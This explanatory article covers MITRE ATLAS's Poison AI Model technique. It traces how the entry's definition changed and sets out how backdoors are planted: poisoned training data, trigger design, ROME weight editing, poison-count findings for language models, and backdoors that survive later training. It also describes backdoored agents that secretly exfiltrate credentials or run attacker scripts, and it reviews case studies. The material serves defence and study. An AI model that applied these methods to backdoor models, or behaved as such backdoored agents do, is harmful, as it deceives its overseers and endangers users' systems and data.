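# Poison AI Model (MITRE ATLAS AML.T0018.000): backdooring models through poisoned training

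## What the ATLAS entry says and how its meaning has changed

Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) is an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It covers attacks that change a model's weights so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. The entry originally described backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a signal. In 2025 MITRE widened it to include any harmful change to the weights but kept the same identifier.

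The numbers are the model's weights. An image classifier or a chatbot is a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the values in it that determine the output for a given input. A training program sets them by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusting the weights a little to shrink the gap. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data, and it is a common way to adapt a model that someone else built.

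Anyone who controls the training data has some control over the weights. Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. "Poisoned model" is a broader term for a model whose weights an attacker has changed, through poisoned data or by other means.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a small pattern in the corner of a picture, an odd word in a sentence, or a physical object in front of a camera. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so a developer who tests it on ordinary inputs will probably see nothing wrong. An attacker can also poison a model without giving it a backdoor, for instance by making it worse overall.

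### How ATLAS is built

MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, works through public-private partnerships and federally funded research centres in the United States. MITRE and Microsoft launched ATLAS in 2020, according to *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities* (Livesay, 2023). The project was first called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE continued to store early ATLAS pages in a code repository of that name. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer networks. In version 2.0.1 of the ATLAS data (MITRE, 2022), 14 of the 16 tactics came from ATT&CK.

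The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, such as keeping a foothold in a system. A technique is a way to achieve that aim, and a sub-technique is a specific form of the technique. Poison AI Model is a sub-technique of Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), so its ID is the parent's ID with .000 added. The catalogue also contains case studies, each covering one incident or research exercise. ATLAS staff break each case study into steps and tag the steps with techniques. The catalogue also lists mitigations, which MITRE describes as security concepts and classes of technology that can keep an attack from succeeding.

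The 2022 release of ATLAS had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Some of this growth comes from companies, which have contributed since 2024 through a programme described in MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026).

The September 2025 release also introduced maturity grades. MITRE grades a technique Feasible if researchers have shown that it works in an academic setting, Demonstrated if a red team (testers who play the attacker) or another demonstration has shown that it is effective on a realistic AI-enabled system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The grade measures evidence of use, not how much damage the technique could do or how easy it is.

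### The current text

The definition of Poison AI Model in version 2026.07 of the official data file, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), is three sentences long. The first makes changed weights the defining feature. The second lists four routes to them:

- **Direct manipulation of the weights.** The attacker opens the model file and alters values in it. Model editing, which changes chosen weights to alter one fact or behaviour without ordinary retraining, belongs here.
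- **Training on poisoned data.** The attacker corrupts the examples, and the training process does the rest.
- **Further fine-tuning.** The attacker takes a finished model and trains it some more, towards a bad end.
- **Any other interference with training.** This is a catch-all. Tampering with the code that measures the model's errors would fit, although MITRE gives no examples.

These routes overlap, since an attacker who fine-tunes a model on poisoned data has used two of them. They also require different levels of access. To edit weights or fine-tune, the attacker needs a copy of the model and a way to get the altered copy into use. An attacker can poison data without access to the model, by planting bad examples where a developer will collect them.

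MITRE's third sentence describes the possible effects. The damage may be limited to targeted categories in predictive models, which sort inputs into classes, or to targeted topics, concepts or facts in generative models. The attacker may instead aim for a general loss of performance. The difference matters to defenders because routine tests will reveal a general decline, while an error about one obscure fact may go unnoticed until someone asks about it.

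MITRE also labels the entry as relevant to agentic AI, in which a model takes actions through software tools, but none of the three effects is specific to agents. For example, a poisoned agent that makes a bad payment whenever it reads a certain company name would have to fit under "targeted concepts".

The entry falls under two tactics, AI Attack Staging and Persistence. AI Attack Staging is the preparation of an attack on a target model. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, where defenders have little chance to interfere. Persistence covers ways to keep a foothold through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. Poisoned weights suit this purpose well because the victim reloads them from a file each time the system starts, and changing passwords does not affect them.

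ATLAS grades the maturity of Poison AI Model as Demonstrated. The parent technique, Manipulate AI Model, has the higher grade of Realized, but that grade probably comes from Embed Malware, which concerns malicious code in model files and is the only one of the four sub-techniques graded Realized. The parent's grade therefore doesn't show that criminals have poisoned weights in the wild.

### From backdoors to any change of weights

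The older versions describe a narrower attack. In site data from March 2022, MITRE called the parent technique Backdoor ML Model and defined it by a trigger. The model performs as expected under typical conditions but gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is in the input. In the sub-technique, then called Poison ML Model, the attacker trains the model on poisoned data or interferes with its training so that it learns to associate the trigger with that output. In the only other sub-technique, Inject Payload, the attacker adds code to the model file that detects the trigger and bypasses the model.

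Everything under AML.T0018 was once a backdoor. The 2022 text did not list direct editing of weights as a route or general degradation as an effect.

The change came in spring 2025, though the dates in the data are inconsistent. Version 5.1.0 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS), from late 2025, has the new parent name, Manipulate AI Model, with a modification date of 14 April 2025. It also has the broad wording of Poison AI Model, but dates it to 11 April 2024. The public can hardly have seen that text so early, because a copy of the catalogue in MISP, an open platform for sharing threat information, still has MITRE's old backdoor wording alongside entries that ATLAS dates to 12 March 2025, such as Malicious Package. MITRE may have drafted the new text in 2024 and held it back. The security company Trend Micro was using the new parent name by June 2025 in its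 Japanese-language guide *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025), which explained it as direct manipulation of a model, including its weights and architecture.

MITRE was changing names across the catalogue at the time, mostly by replacing "ML" with "AI", so "Poison ML Model" became "Poison AI Model". But AML.T0018 changed in meaning as well as wording. MITRE made a similar change to the Persistence tactic. In 2022, its examples of what attackers leave behind were poisoned training data and backdoored models; since April 2025, the second example has been "manipulated AI models".

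The wider wording covers cases like PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited a language model to give one false answer. Every user who asks the question gets the falsehood, and nobody has to add a signal to the input. The edited model clearly fits the new definition, under "facts", but it fits the old one badly. In the older texts a trigger is something that the attacker adds to an input, and ATLAS has a separate technique for adding it. The question itself could be called the trigger, but then any wrong answer would have one and the term would be too broad to be useful.

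After the rewrite, neither the parent nor Poison AI Model mentioned triggers. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, still displays the parent's text from that period as MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*. That text covers changed weights, changed architecture and embedded malware, but does not specify when the bad behaviour appears. On 31 July 2026, MITRE revised the parent again and restored the idea of conditional behaviour. Under the new text, manipulated models may behave as expected in ordinary conditions and turn malicious "only for selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". Because of the word "may", a backdoor is now one possible form of manipulation, whereas in 2022 it was the only one.

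MITRE did not change the definition of Poison AI Model to match. In the July 2026 file, the word "backdoor" appears in the definitions of Training Data Poisoning and Modify AI Model Architecture, but not in the three-sentence definition of Poison AI Model, which started out as the backdoor entry. Backdoors in the weights still belong under Poison AI Model, because training on poisoned data is one of the four routes, and in version 5.1.0 MITRE still describes Insert Backdoor Trigger as a technique that attackers use together with Poison AI Model.

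The entry's reference list is empty in version 2026.07. None of the three older texts cites BadNets or the Trojan attack paper, two early academic demonstrations of backdoored neural networks, and the only reference in the MISP copy is a link to ATLAS's own page. Other ATLAS entries do list references, with six in the entry on attackers' use of generative AI and two in the one on resource-intensive queries. Any link between this entry and a particular paper is therefore the reader's own inference, even if it is a reasonable one.

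### Where the entry stops and its neighbours begin

Several other techniques are similar to this one, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by what the attacker alters. The grades in the table's first five rows come from MITRE's July 2026 file, and the rest come from MITRE's version 5.1.0.

| Technique | What the attacker alters or does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | The weights | Demonstrated |
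| Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) | The model's layers, or the processing before and after them | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) | The model file, by adding code that attacks the computer | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | The templates and settings that assemble a language model's input | Demonstrated |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | The training data, its labels, or the feedback that goes into it | Realized |
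| Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | The input to a model that already has a backdoor | Demonstrated |
| Publishing poisoned datasets and models (AML.T0115, formerly AML.T0019 and AML.T0058) | Puts the poisoned item where victims will find it | Datasets: Demonstrated; models: Realized |

A single attack can involve many of these. Suppose an online marketplace uses an image model to catch counterfeit handbags, and a seller wants to get her counterfeits past it.

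1. She downloads a public set of product photographs, pastes a small green sticker onto 500 pictures of fakes, and relabels those pictures "genuine". This is Training Data Poisoning.
2. She fine-tunes an open image model on the altered set. The weights now tie the sticker to the answer "genuine", so this is Poison AI Model. She is still working on her own computer, and the tactic is AI Attack Staging.
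3. She uploads the model to a public registry under a plausible name, which is the publishing technique.
4. The marketplace downloads the model and puts it to work. ATLAS has a technique for this as well, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010). The poisoned weights are now part of the marketplace's own system, and the Persistence side of the entry applies.
5. She fixes a green sticker to the clasp of a fake bag, photographs it and lists it for sale. This is Insert Backdoor Trigger. The model answers "genuine", and the bag goes on sale.

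Small changes to the plan would put it under a different entry. If she leaves the original weights alone and adds a second, tiny network that recognises the sticker and overrides the model's answer, she has modified the architecture. The marketplace would see the same behaviour, but an investigator who compared the original network's weights with a clean copy would find no difference. If she hides a program in the model file that runs when the marketplace loads it and steals customer records, the entry is Embed Malware, and the model may still classify handbags correctly.

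On 31 July 2026, MITRE added Modify Prompt Construction Logic, a sub-technique that applies to language models. Some file formats, such as GGUF, bundle the weights with the template that wraps each user's message before the model receives it. An attacker who writes a hidden instruction into that template can steer the model's answers, and MITRE states that this works without any change to the weights. Before this addition, no sub-technique fitted such an attack well.

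She could also train the model to pass every fake of one particular brand. Nobody would then need to add a sticker or anything else to a photograph, so the attack would no longer include Insert Backdoor Trigger. It would still be Poison AI Model, with its effect on a targeted category. Under the 2022 wording, it would have had no clear place under AML.T0018 because it has no trigger.

The hardest distinction to draw is between poisoning data and poisoning a model, because the first often causes the second. Their definitions also used to depend on each other more than they do now. D3FEND's copy of MITRE's earlier text for *Poison Training Data* describes a vulnerability that lies dormant in the model until the model receives an input with a backdoor trigger. In July 2026 MITRE gave that technique its present name and also widened it to include biased or unsafe behaviour and degraded performance.

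Now suppose the seller publishes only her doctored photographs, and the marketplace trains its own model on them. She has poisoned training data, but it is unclear whether she has also carried out Poison AI Model. The definition describes the adversary as "training the model on poisoned data", and here the victim ran the training, though the weights came out just as bad. An analyst could defend using one tag or both. This ambiguity may help explain why Training Data Poisoning is graded Realized and Poison AI Model is not. Evidence that an attacker corrupted a dataset in a real incident supports the first grade, and whoever records the incident may never examine what happened to the weights.

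## How a model learns a backdoor from poisoned data

A training program handles poisoned examples like any others. If some examples pair a trigger with the attacker's answer, the weights that best fit the data will encode that pairing, so the attacker doesn't need to change the training code.

### The training objective

Engineers call the gap between outputs and labels the loss. Suppose that a share ε of the training examples carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and that the rest are clean. The average loss then has two parts:

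total loss = (1 − ε) × (loss on clean examples) + ε × (loss on triggered examples, scored against the attacker's label)

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) starts from a weighted sum of this kind, in which each part has a matching test score. The score for the first part is clean accuracy, which is how often the model is right on inputs without the trigger. The score for the second is attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. An attacker wants both scores to be high, and training raises both.

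This example returns to the handbag seller, with new invented numbers. The marketplace trains its model on 10,000 photographs, half of genuine bags and half of fakes. Of the photographs of fakes, 100 show a green sticker and have the label "genuine", so the poisoned fraction ε is 0.01. For simplicity, each disagreement with a label counts as one unit of loss. The example compares three models that training might produce.

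| Model | Disagreements on 9,900 clean photographs | Disagreements on 100 poisoned photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores stickers | 198 | 98 | 296 |
| Passes almost any bag with a sticker | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| Passes every bag | 4,900 | 0 | 4,900 |

Training favours the backdoored model in the second row. The third row shows that the backdoor stays narrow because any looser rule would greatly increase the loss on the 4,900 clean fakes.

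The marketplace tests each model on 2,000 new photographs without stickers. The first two models each get 40 wrong, for a clean accuracy of 98%. They differ only on fakes with stickers. Out of 200 of those, the first model passes about 4 and the second about 196, so the attack success rates are 2% and 98%. A bigger clean test set would not reveal this difference, because it would have no stickers either.

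The example assumes that the backdoor does not harm performance on clean images, which slightly favours the attacker. Halder and colleagues calculated the harm for an idealised case in which the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at its minimum. The poison then moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, but clean loss rises only with ε squared, so halving the share of poison cuts the damage to a quarter. In their language-model experiments, which used random corruption rather than a backdoor, the damage instead grew as a non-integer power of ε.

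### Attacks on image models

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies the case where a user pays someone else to train a network. The user sends the trainer a network design and a training set, gets weights back, and accepts them if they score well enough on images the trainer has never had. A malicious trainer can't change the design, so the weights have to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues mostly produced such weights by poisoning the training data, although their threat model also lets the trainer change the training settings or write the weights by hand.

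Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which a network trained on clean data was 99.5% accurate. They added copies of training images with false labels and a bright pixel or small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in normal images. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, while error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network trained on clean data. Some filters in the first layer of the poisoned networks appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. However, the attack needed much more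 poison than the handbag example suggests. The lowest share they highlight is 10% of the training set.

Their second task was to detect US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned networks labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3% for the yellow square, 87.1% for the bomb and 90.2% for the flower, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

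The backdoor also survived a move to a new task. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might do. The new network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 72.7% for an unpoisoned equivalent. On triggered images, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the unpoisoned network. The neurons that respond to the trigger were in layers that the retraining had not changed. The team then strengthened the backdoor by editing the weights directly, rather than by poisoning training data. Multiplying the input weights of those neurons by 20 before the transfer reduced accuracy to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones.

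Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, dealt with an attacker who has a finished model but none of its training data. Developers often publish the one without the other. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker computes a trigger that strongly excites a few chosen neurons inside the model.
2. For each possible answer, the attacker reconstructs an input that the model assigns to that answer with high confidence. For a face-recognition model, these images usually look nothing like the people they stand for, but they do the same job in training.
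3. The attacker retrains the later layers on the reconstructed inputs, with and without the trigger. The copies without it preserve the model's normal behaviour.

Liu and colleagues applied this to four models that recognise faces, speech, age and the attitude of a sentence, and to a fifth that steers a simulated car. On average, the altered models made 2.35% more errors on ordinary data, and the attack succeeded on 96.58% of triggered inputs drawn from the original datasets. A simpler method, fine-tuning the face model on public photographs stamped with the trigger, worked on only 36% of triggered images of people from the original training set. Such fine-tuning changes the weights too little to override what the model has already learned about those faces.

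Besides requiring different access than poisoning someone else's dataset, this attack lets the attacker control the retraining and test the result before releasing it. Someone who plants bad examples in a public dataset may never learn whether the attack worked. A developer can search a poisoned dataset for bad examples, but a Trojaned model's original training data may have been clean.

A reviewer who looks at a poisoned photograph may notice that its label is wrong. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to examples that are already correctly labelled, such as by putting a sticker on genuine bags labelled "genuine". However, the model can then learn the answer from the bag and ignore the sticker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) explain in *Homeopathic Learning* that Turner and colleagues got round this in 2019 by weakening the natural features of the poisoned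 images, which makes the trigger a more useful clue.

### How much poison a language model needs

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison in pretraining data as a share of the text, often 0.1%. Large models therefore seemed safer, because an attacker would have to supply more poison as training sets grew.

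Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard amount, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

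The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

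A smaller ε doesn't necessarily make the poison less effective. Adding clean text lowers ε, the poison's share of the training data, without removing any poisoned documents, and text that never contains the trigger probably does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. Training works through the data a batch at a time, and Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

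The pattern held in their other experiments. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to make the same switch, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely grows. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more. Raising it cut the number needed in the smallest dataset from 90 to 20.

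The figure of 250 documents applies only to gibberish, which is among the simplest behaviours to implant, and to models of up to 13 billion weights, far smaller than the largest now in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

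Work from 2026 on more harmful behaviours also supports the importance of the number of poisoned examples, but more were needed. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) fine-tuned agents to upload the user's credentials without mentioning it once the system date reached 2026. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether the number of poisoned examples is what matters than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning, where it varied a hundredfold.

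Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data kept the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models showed the backdoor behavior on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. As in the third row of the handbag table, a looser rule adds little to the training loss when there are too few clean examples.

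Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, provide the best check on how far the figure of 250 generalizes. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. With poison at 0.1% of the text and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so the rate per attempt is lower. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

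Hu and colleagues then cut the poison to 2,500 documents, and the rare-string backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. An attacker with many targets might accept that rate, but Souly and colleagues reliably triggered gibberish with only 250 documents. The amount of poison needed seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the trigger, even if it depends little on the amount of clean text.

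In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean data made the poison stronger. They instructed a model to answer only in German, had it write lists of numbers, and used 5,000 of these lists as poison. Each list answered a request from a user called Michael, and none contained any German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

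Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause unclear. The name and the number task always appear together, and training tends to attribute the odd behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name shift the association to the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is:

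share = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c express how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones raises it to 76%. The formula does not explain why enough poison sometimes works without clean data, and Clarke and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis.

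They saw a similar effect in a small digit classifier. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. When they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, the share of other digits that the patch turned into 7s rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. The patch nearly always worked on the digits they had poisoned directly, with or without the extra data. Clean data therefore affected how far the backdoor spread beyond the poisoned cases, which is a different question from the one Souly and colleagues asked.

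### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and their customers may fine-tune it again. Evidence from before 2025 was mixed on whether backdoors survive this later training. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, while Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors meant to unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

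Souly and colleagues tested how later training affects some of their backdoors, but they did not put their gibberish models through realistic later training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German switch. Fine-tuning that directly opposed it, with German questions and English answers, worked much faster. 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar fine-tuning brought it close to zero on Pythia. These results are encouraging, but the team knew which behaviour to train against, and a real defender usually would not.

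Hu and colleagues used a fuller sequence of training stages, and their backdoor survived it. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the attack success rate was 92.0% after instruction training, 91.3% after preference training (which uses pairs of better and worse answers) and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

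*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result for preference training. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning produced a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, but clean preference training then deactivated it. Both studies took their preference data from the same public collection, Anthropic's examples of helpful and harmless answers. The results probably differ because this data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behavior the refusal backdoor had undone, but has little to do with running a script from a command line. The studies also planted their backdoors at different stages, which may also explain part of the difference.

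Fine-tuning a backdoored model on an unrelated task can leave the backdoor partly working. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggered the model to leak its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on news classification, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned on the same task.

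Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They installed a second backdoor, then trained the model to stop responding to it, hoping this would remove the original too. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. The second step was much more effective, leaving the original attack's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights. One of the cleaned models behaved normally on the original trigger, but its middle layers still contained traces of the backdoor.

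## Which attacks are filed under the entry and how security teams use it

The July 2026 file contains 68 case studies, and MITRE tags three of them with Poison AI Model. None involves poisoned training data. In two, researchers directly edited facts in a language model. In the third, researchers found stored models whose weights an intruder could have changed. MITRE classes all three as exercises rather than incidents and dates them to July, August and September 2023.

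### PoisonGPT

PoisonGPT (AML.CS0019) fits the current definition best. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security describe changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model with about 6 billion weights released by the research group EleutherAI. They imagine a school that builds a history chatbot on the altered model. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the chatbot names Yuri Gagarin, but it answers another question correctly.

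They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022. ROME treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. When the model processes the last token of a subject, such as "first man who landed on the moon", the layer computes a list of numbers that identifies the subject, called the key. It then multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W. The result, called the value, carries facts about the subject to later layers. Changing a fact takes three steps:

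1. Run the model on several short texts that mention the subject, and average the keys to get k.
2. Search for a new value, v, that makes the model continue with "Yuri Gagarin". The search adjusts v and leaves the weights alone.
3. Add a correction to W so that k now produces v.

The correction is:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. For other keys, the output changes according to how much they overlap with k, so answers about unrelated subjects should barely change. In GPT-J-6B, W holds about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the model. The attacker needs no training set, and Huynh and Hardouin specified their edit with a sentence template, a subject and a new ending.

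They then compared the edited model with the original on a benchmark called ToxiGen and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. This is limited evidence of stealth, because ToxiGen measures how well a model recognises hateful statements about minority groups and has no questions about the moon. The result shows that the edit did little damage to an unrelated skill. A history quiz that covered Apollo 11 would probably have caught the error, although no quiz can cover every fact an attacker might choose. Huynh and Hardouin make a similar point about the limits of benchmarks. They were also promoting a planned product for proving which data and code produced a model.

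They uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public model registry, under the account name "EleuterAI", which drops one letter from "EleutherAI". Hugging Face disabled the repository after they disclosed the exercise. MITRE says only that users could have been harmed. Huynh later called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact" in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. He said that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload.

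### Hijacked accounts and open registries

The second case (AML.CS0027) is mostly about gaining access. Adrian Wood, a security researcher who uses the name threlfall, registered organisation accounts on Hugging Face that impersonated real companies. Employees thought the accounts were official and asked to join. Some uploaded private models, which Wood could then read and replace. He hid Sliver, an open-source program for controlling computers remotely, in a model file so that loading the model would give him access to the company's systems.

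The case study has 16 steps, and the Poison AI Model tag appears only on the fifteenth. In that step, Wood used EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for editing facts in language models, to plant false facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. But MITRE ATLAS describes the search for the victim's own models, two steps earlier, as something he could have done. The case study therefore combines an intrusion with a separate demonstration of model editing, and does not record a company using an edited model.

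Wood was attracted mainly by access, because machine-learning engineers work with restricted data and breaking into their environment puts an attacker close to a company's most valuable assets (*You sound … confused, anyways*). In *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), he worried less about the existence of malicious models than about the Hugging Face features that make people likely to run them, most of all the way organisation accounts work.

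Trend Micro's case (AML.CS0028) concerns container registries, which store software packaged with everything it needs to run. Oliveira and Fiser report in *Silent Sabotage* that more than 8,000 registries were exposed to the internet, and about 70% of them allowed too much access, such as letting outsiders upload files. They downloaded more than 20,000 packages and found 1,453 different models, including some for recognising faces and identity documents. An intruder could alter a model's weights and upload the package again under the same name and version tag. The owner's automated systems might then deploy it without anyone noticing.

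The ATLAS version of the case study does not support Trend Micro's description of it as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack". It mentions no poisoned data, and the step about weights describes what an adversary could do. Oliveira and Fiser simulated their attack. The exposed registries and the opportunity to tamper with the models were real, but nobody in the case study altered a victim's weights. MITRE dates the case study to September 2023, but Trend Micro says that 8,000 registries is double the number seen in 2023, so some of the research is probably later.

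MITRE files the two edits under the AI Attack Staging tactic because the researchers made them on their own copies. But it files Trend Micro's hypothetical change under Persistence because the intruder would replace a model in the victim's storage.

Trend Micro counted 31 accepted ATLAS case studies when it announced its own case study. The total has more than doubled since, but none of the later ones is tagged Poison AI Model. Many of them concern AI agents that follow instructions hidden in emails, documents or web pages.

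### Poisoning cases under other entries

Several other case studies involve poisoned data or triggers, and MITRE files them elsewhere.

| Case study | What happened | Technique | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (AML.CS0009) | Twitter users fed abusive language to a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations | Training Data Poisoning | None |
| VirusTotal samples (AML.CS0002) | Someone uploaded altered ransomware files to a shared malware collection | Training Data Poisoning | None |
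| Split-view poisoning (AML.CS0025) | Researchers bought expired web domains that still supplied parts of large datasets | Training Data Poisoning | None |
| Neural payload (AML.CS0013) | Researchers added a second network to models from Android apps | Modify AI Model Architecture | A visual pattern or object |
| Chat-template backdoor (AML.CS0064) | An attacker changes the template bundled with an open model | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | A phrase or a context |

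Split-view poisoning exploits how people distribute large datasets. Many are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the content separately. If a domain has expired since the curator compiled the list, an attacker can buy it and serve different content. Carlini and colleagues found enough domains for sale to poison each of ten popular datasets, and MITRE notes that poisoning as little as 0.01% of the data can be enough.

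The researchers only logged requests to the domains they had bought, to show that people were still downloading the data. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists web-scale poisoning beside Tay among prominent real-world cases, but MITRE more accurately classifies it as an exercise.

None of the 68 case studies records a victim's model learning a trigger from poisoned training data, the attack the entry originally described.

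This gap may come from the tagging, since an analyst who records the poisoned data may not also tag the resulting poisoned model. The case studies support this explanation. For Tay, MITRE tagged the users' abuse as Training Data Poisoning and the chatbot's changed behaviour as Erode AI Model Integrity, a technique that describes the harm done. No step covers the change to the model itself. For split-view poisoning, MITRE writes that models trained on the altered dataset "are poisoned", but again uses the Erode AI Model Integrity tag. The word "poisoned" also appears in the neural payload case, where the researchers "poisoned the victim model" by adding a network to it.

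If MITRE added the tag wherever poisoned data might have changed a model, Tay would become the entry's first real incident, which might justify raising its grade from Demonstrated to Realized. The VirusTotal case might qualify too. Several security vendors began to classify the altered files as ransomware even though most of the files would not run, which suggests that the vendors' models had learned from the bad samples.

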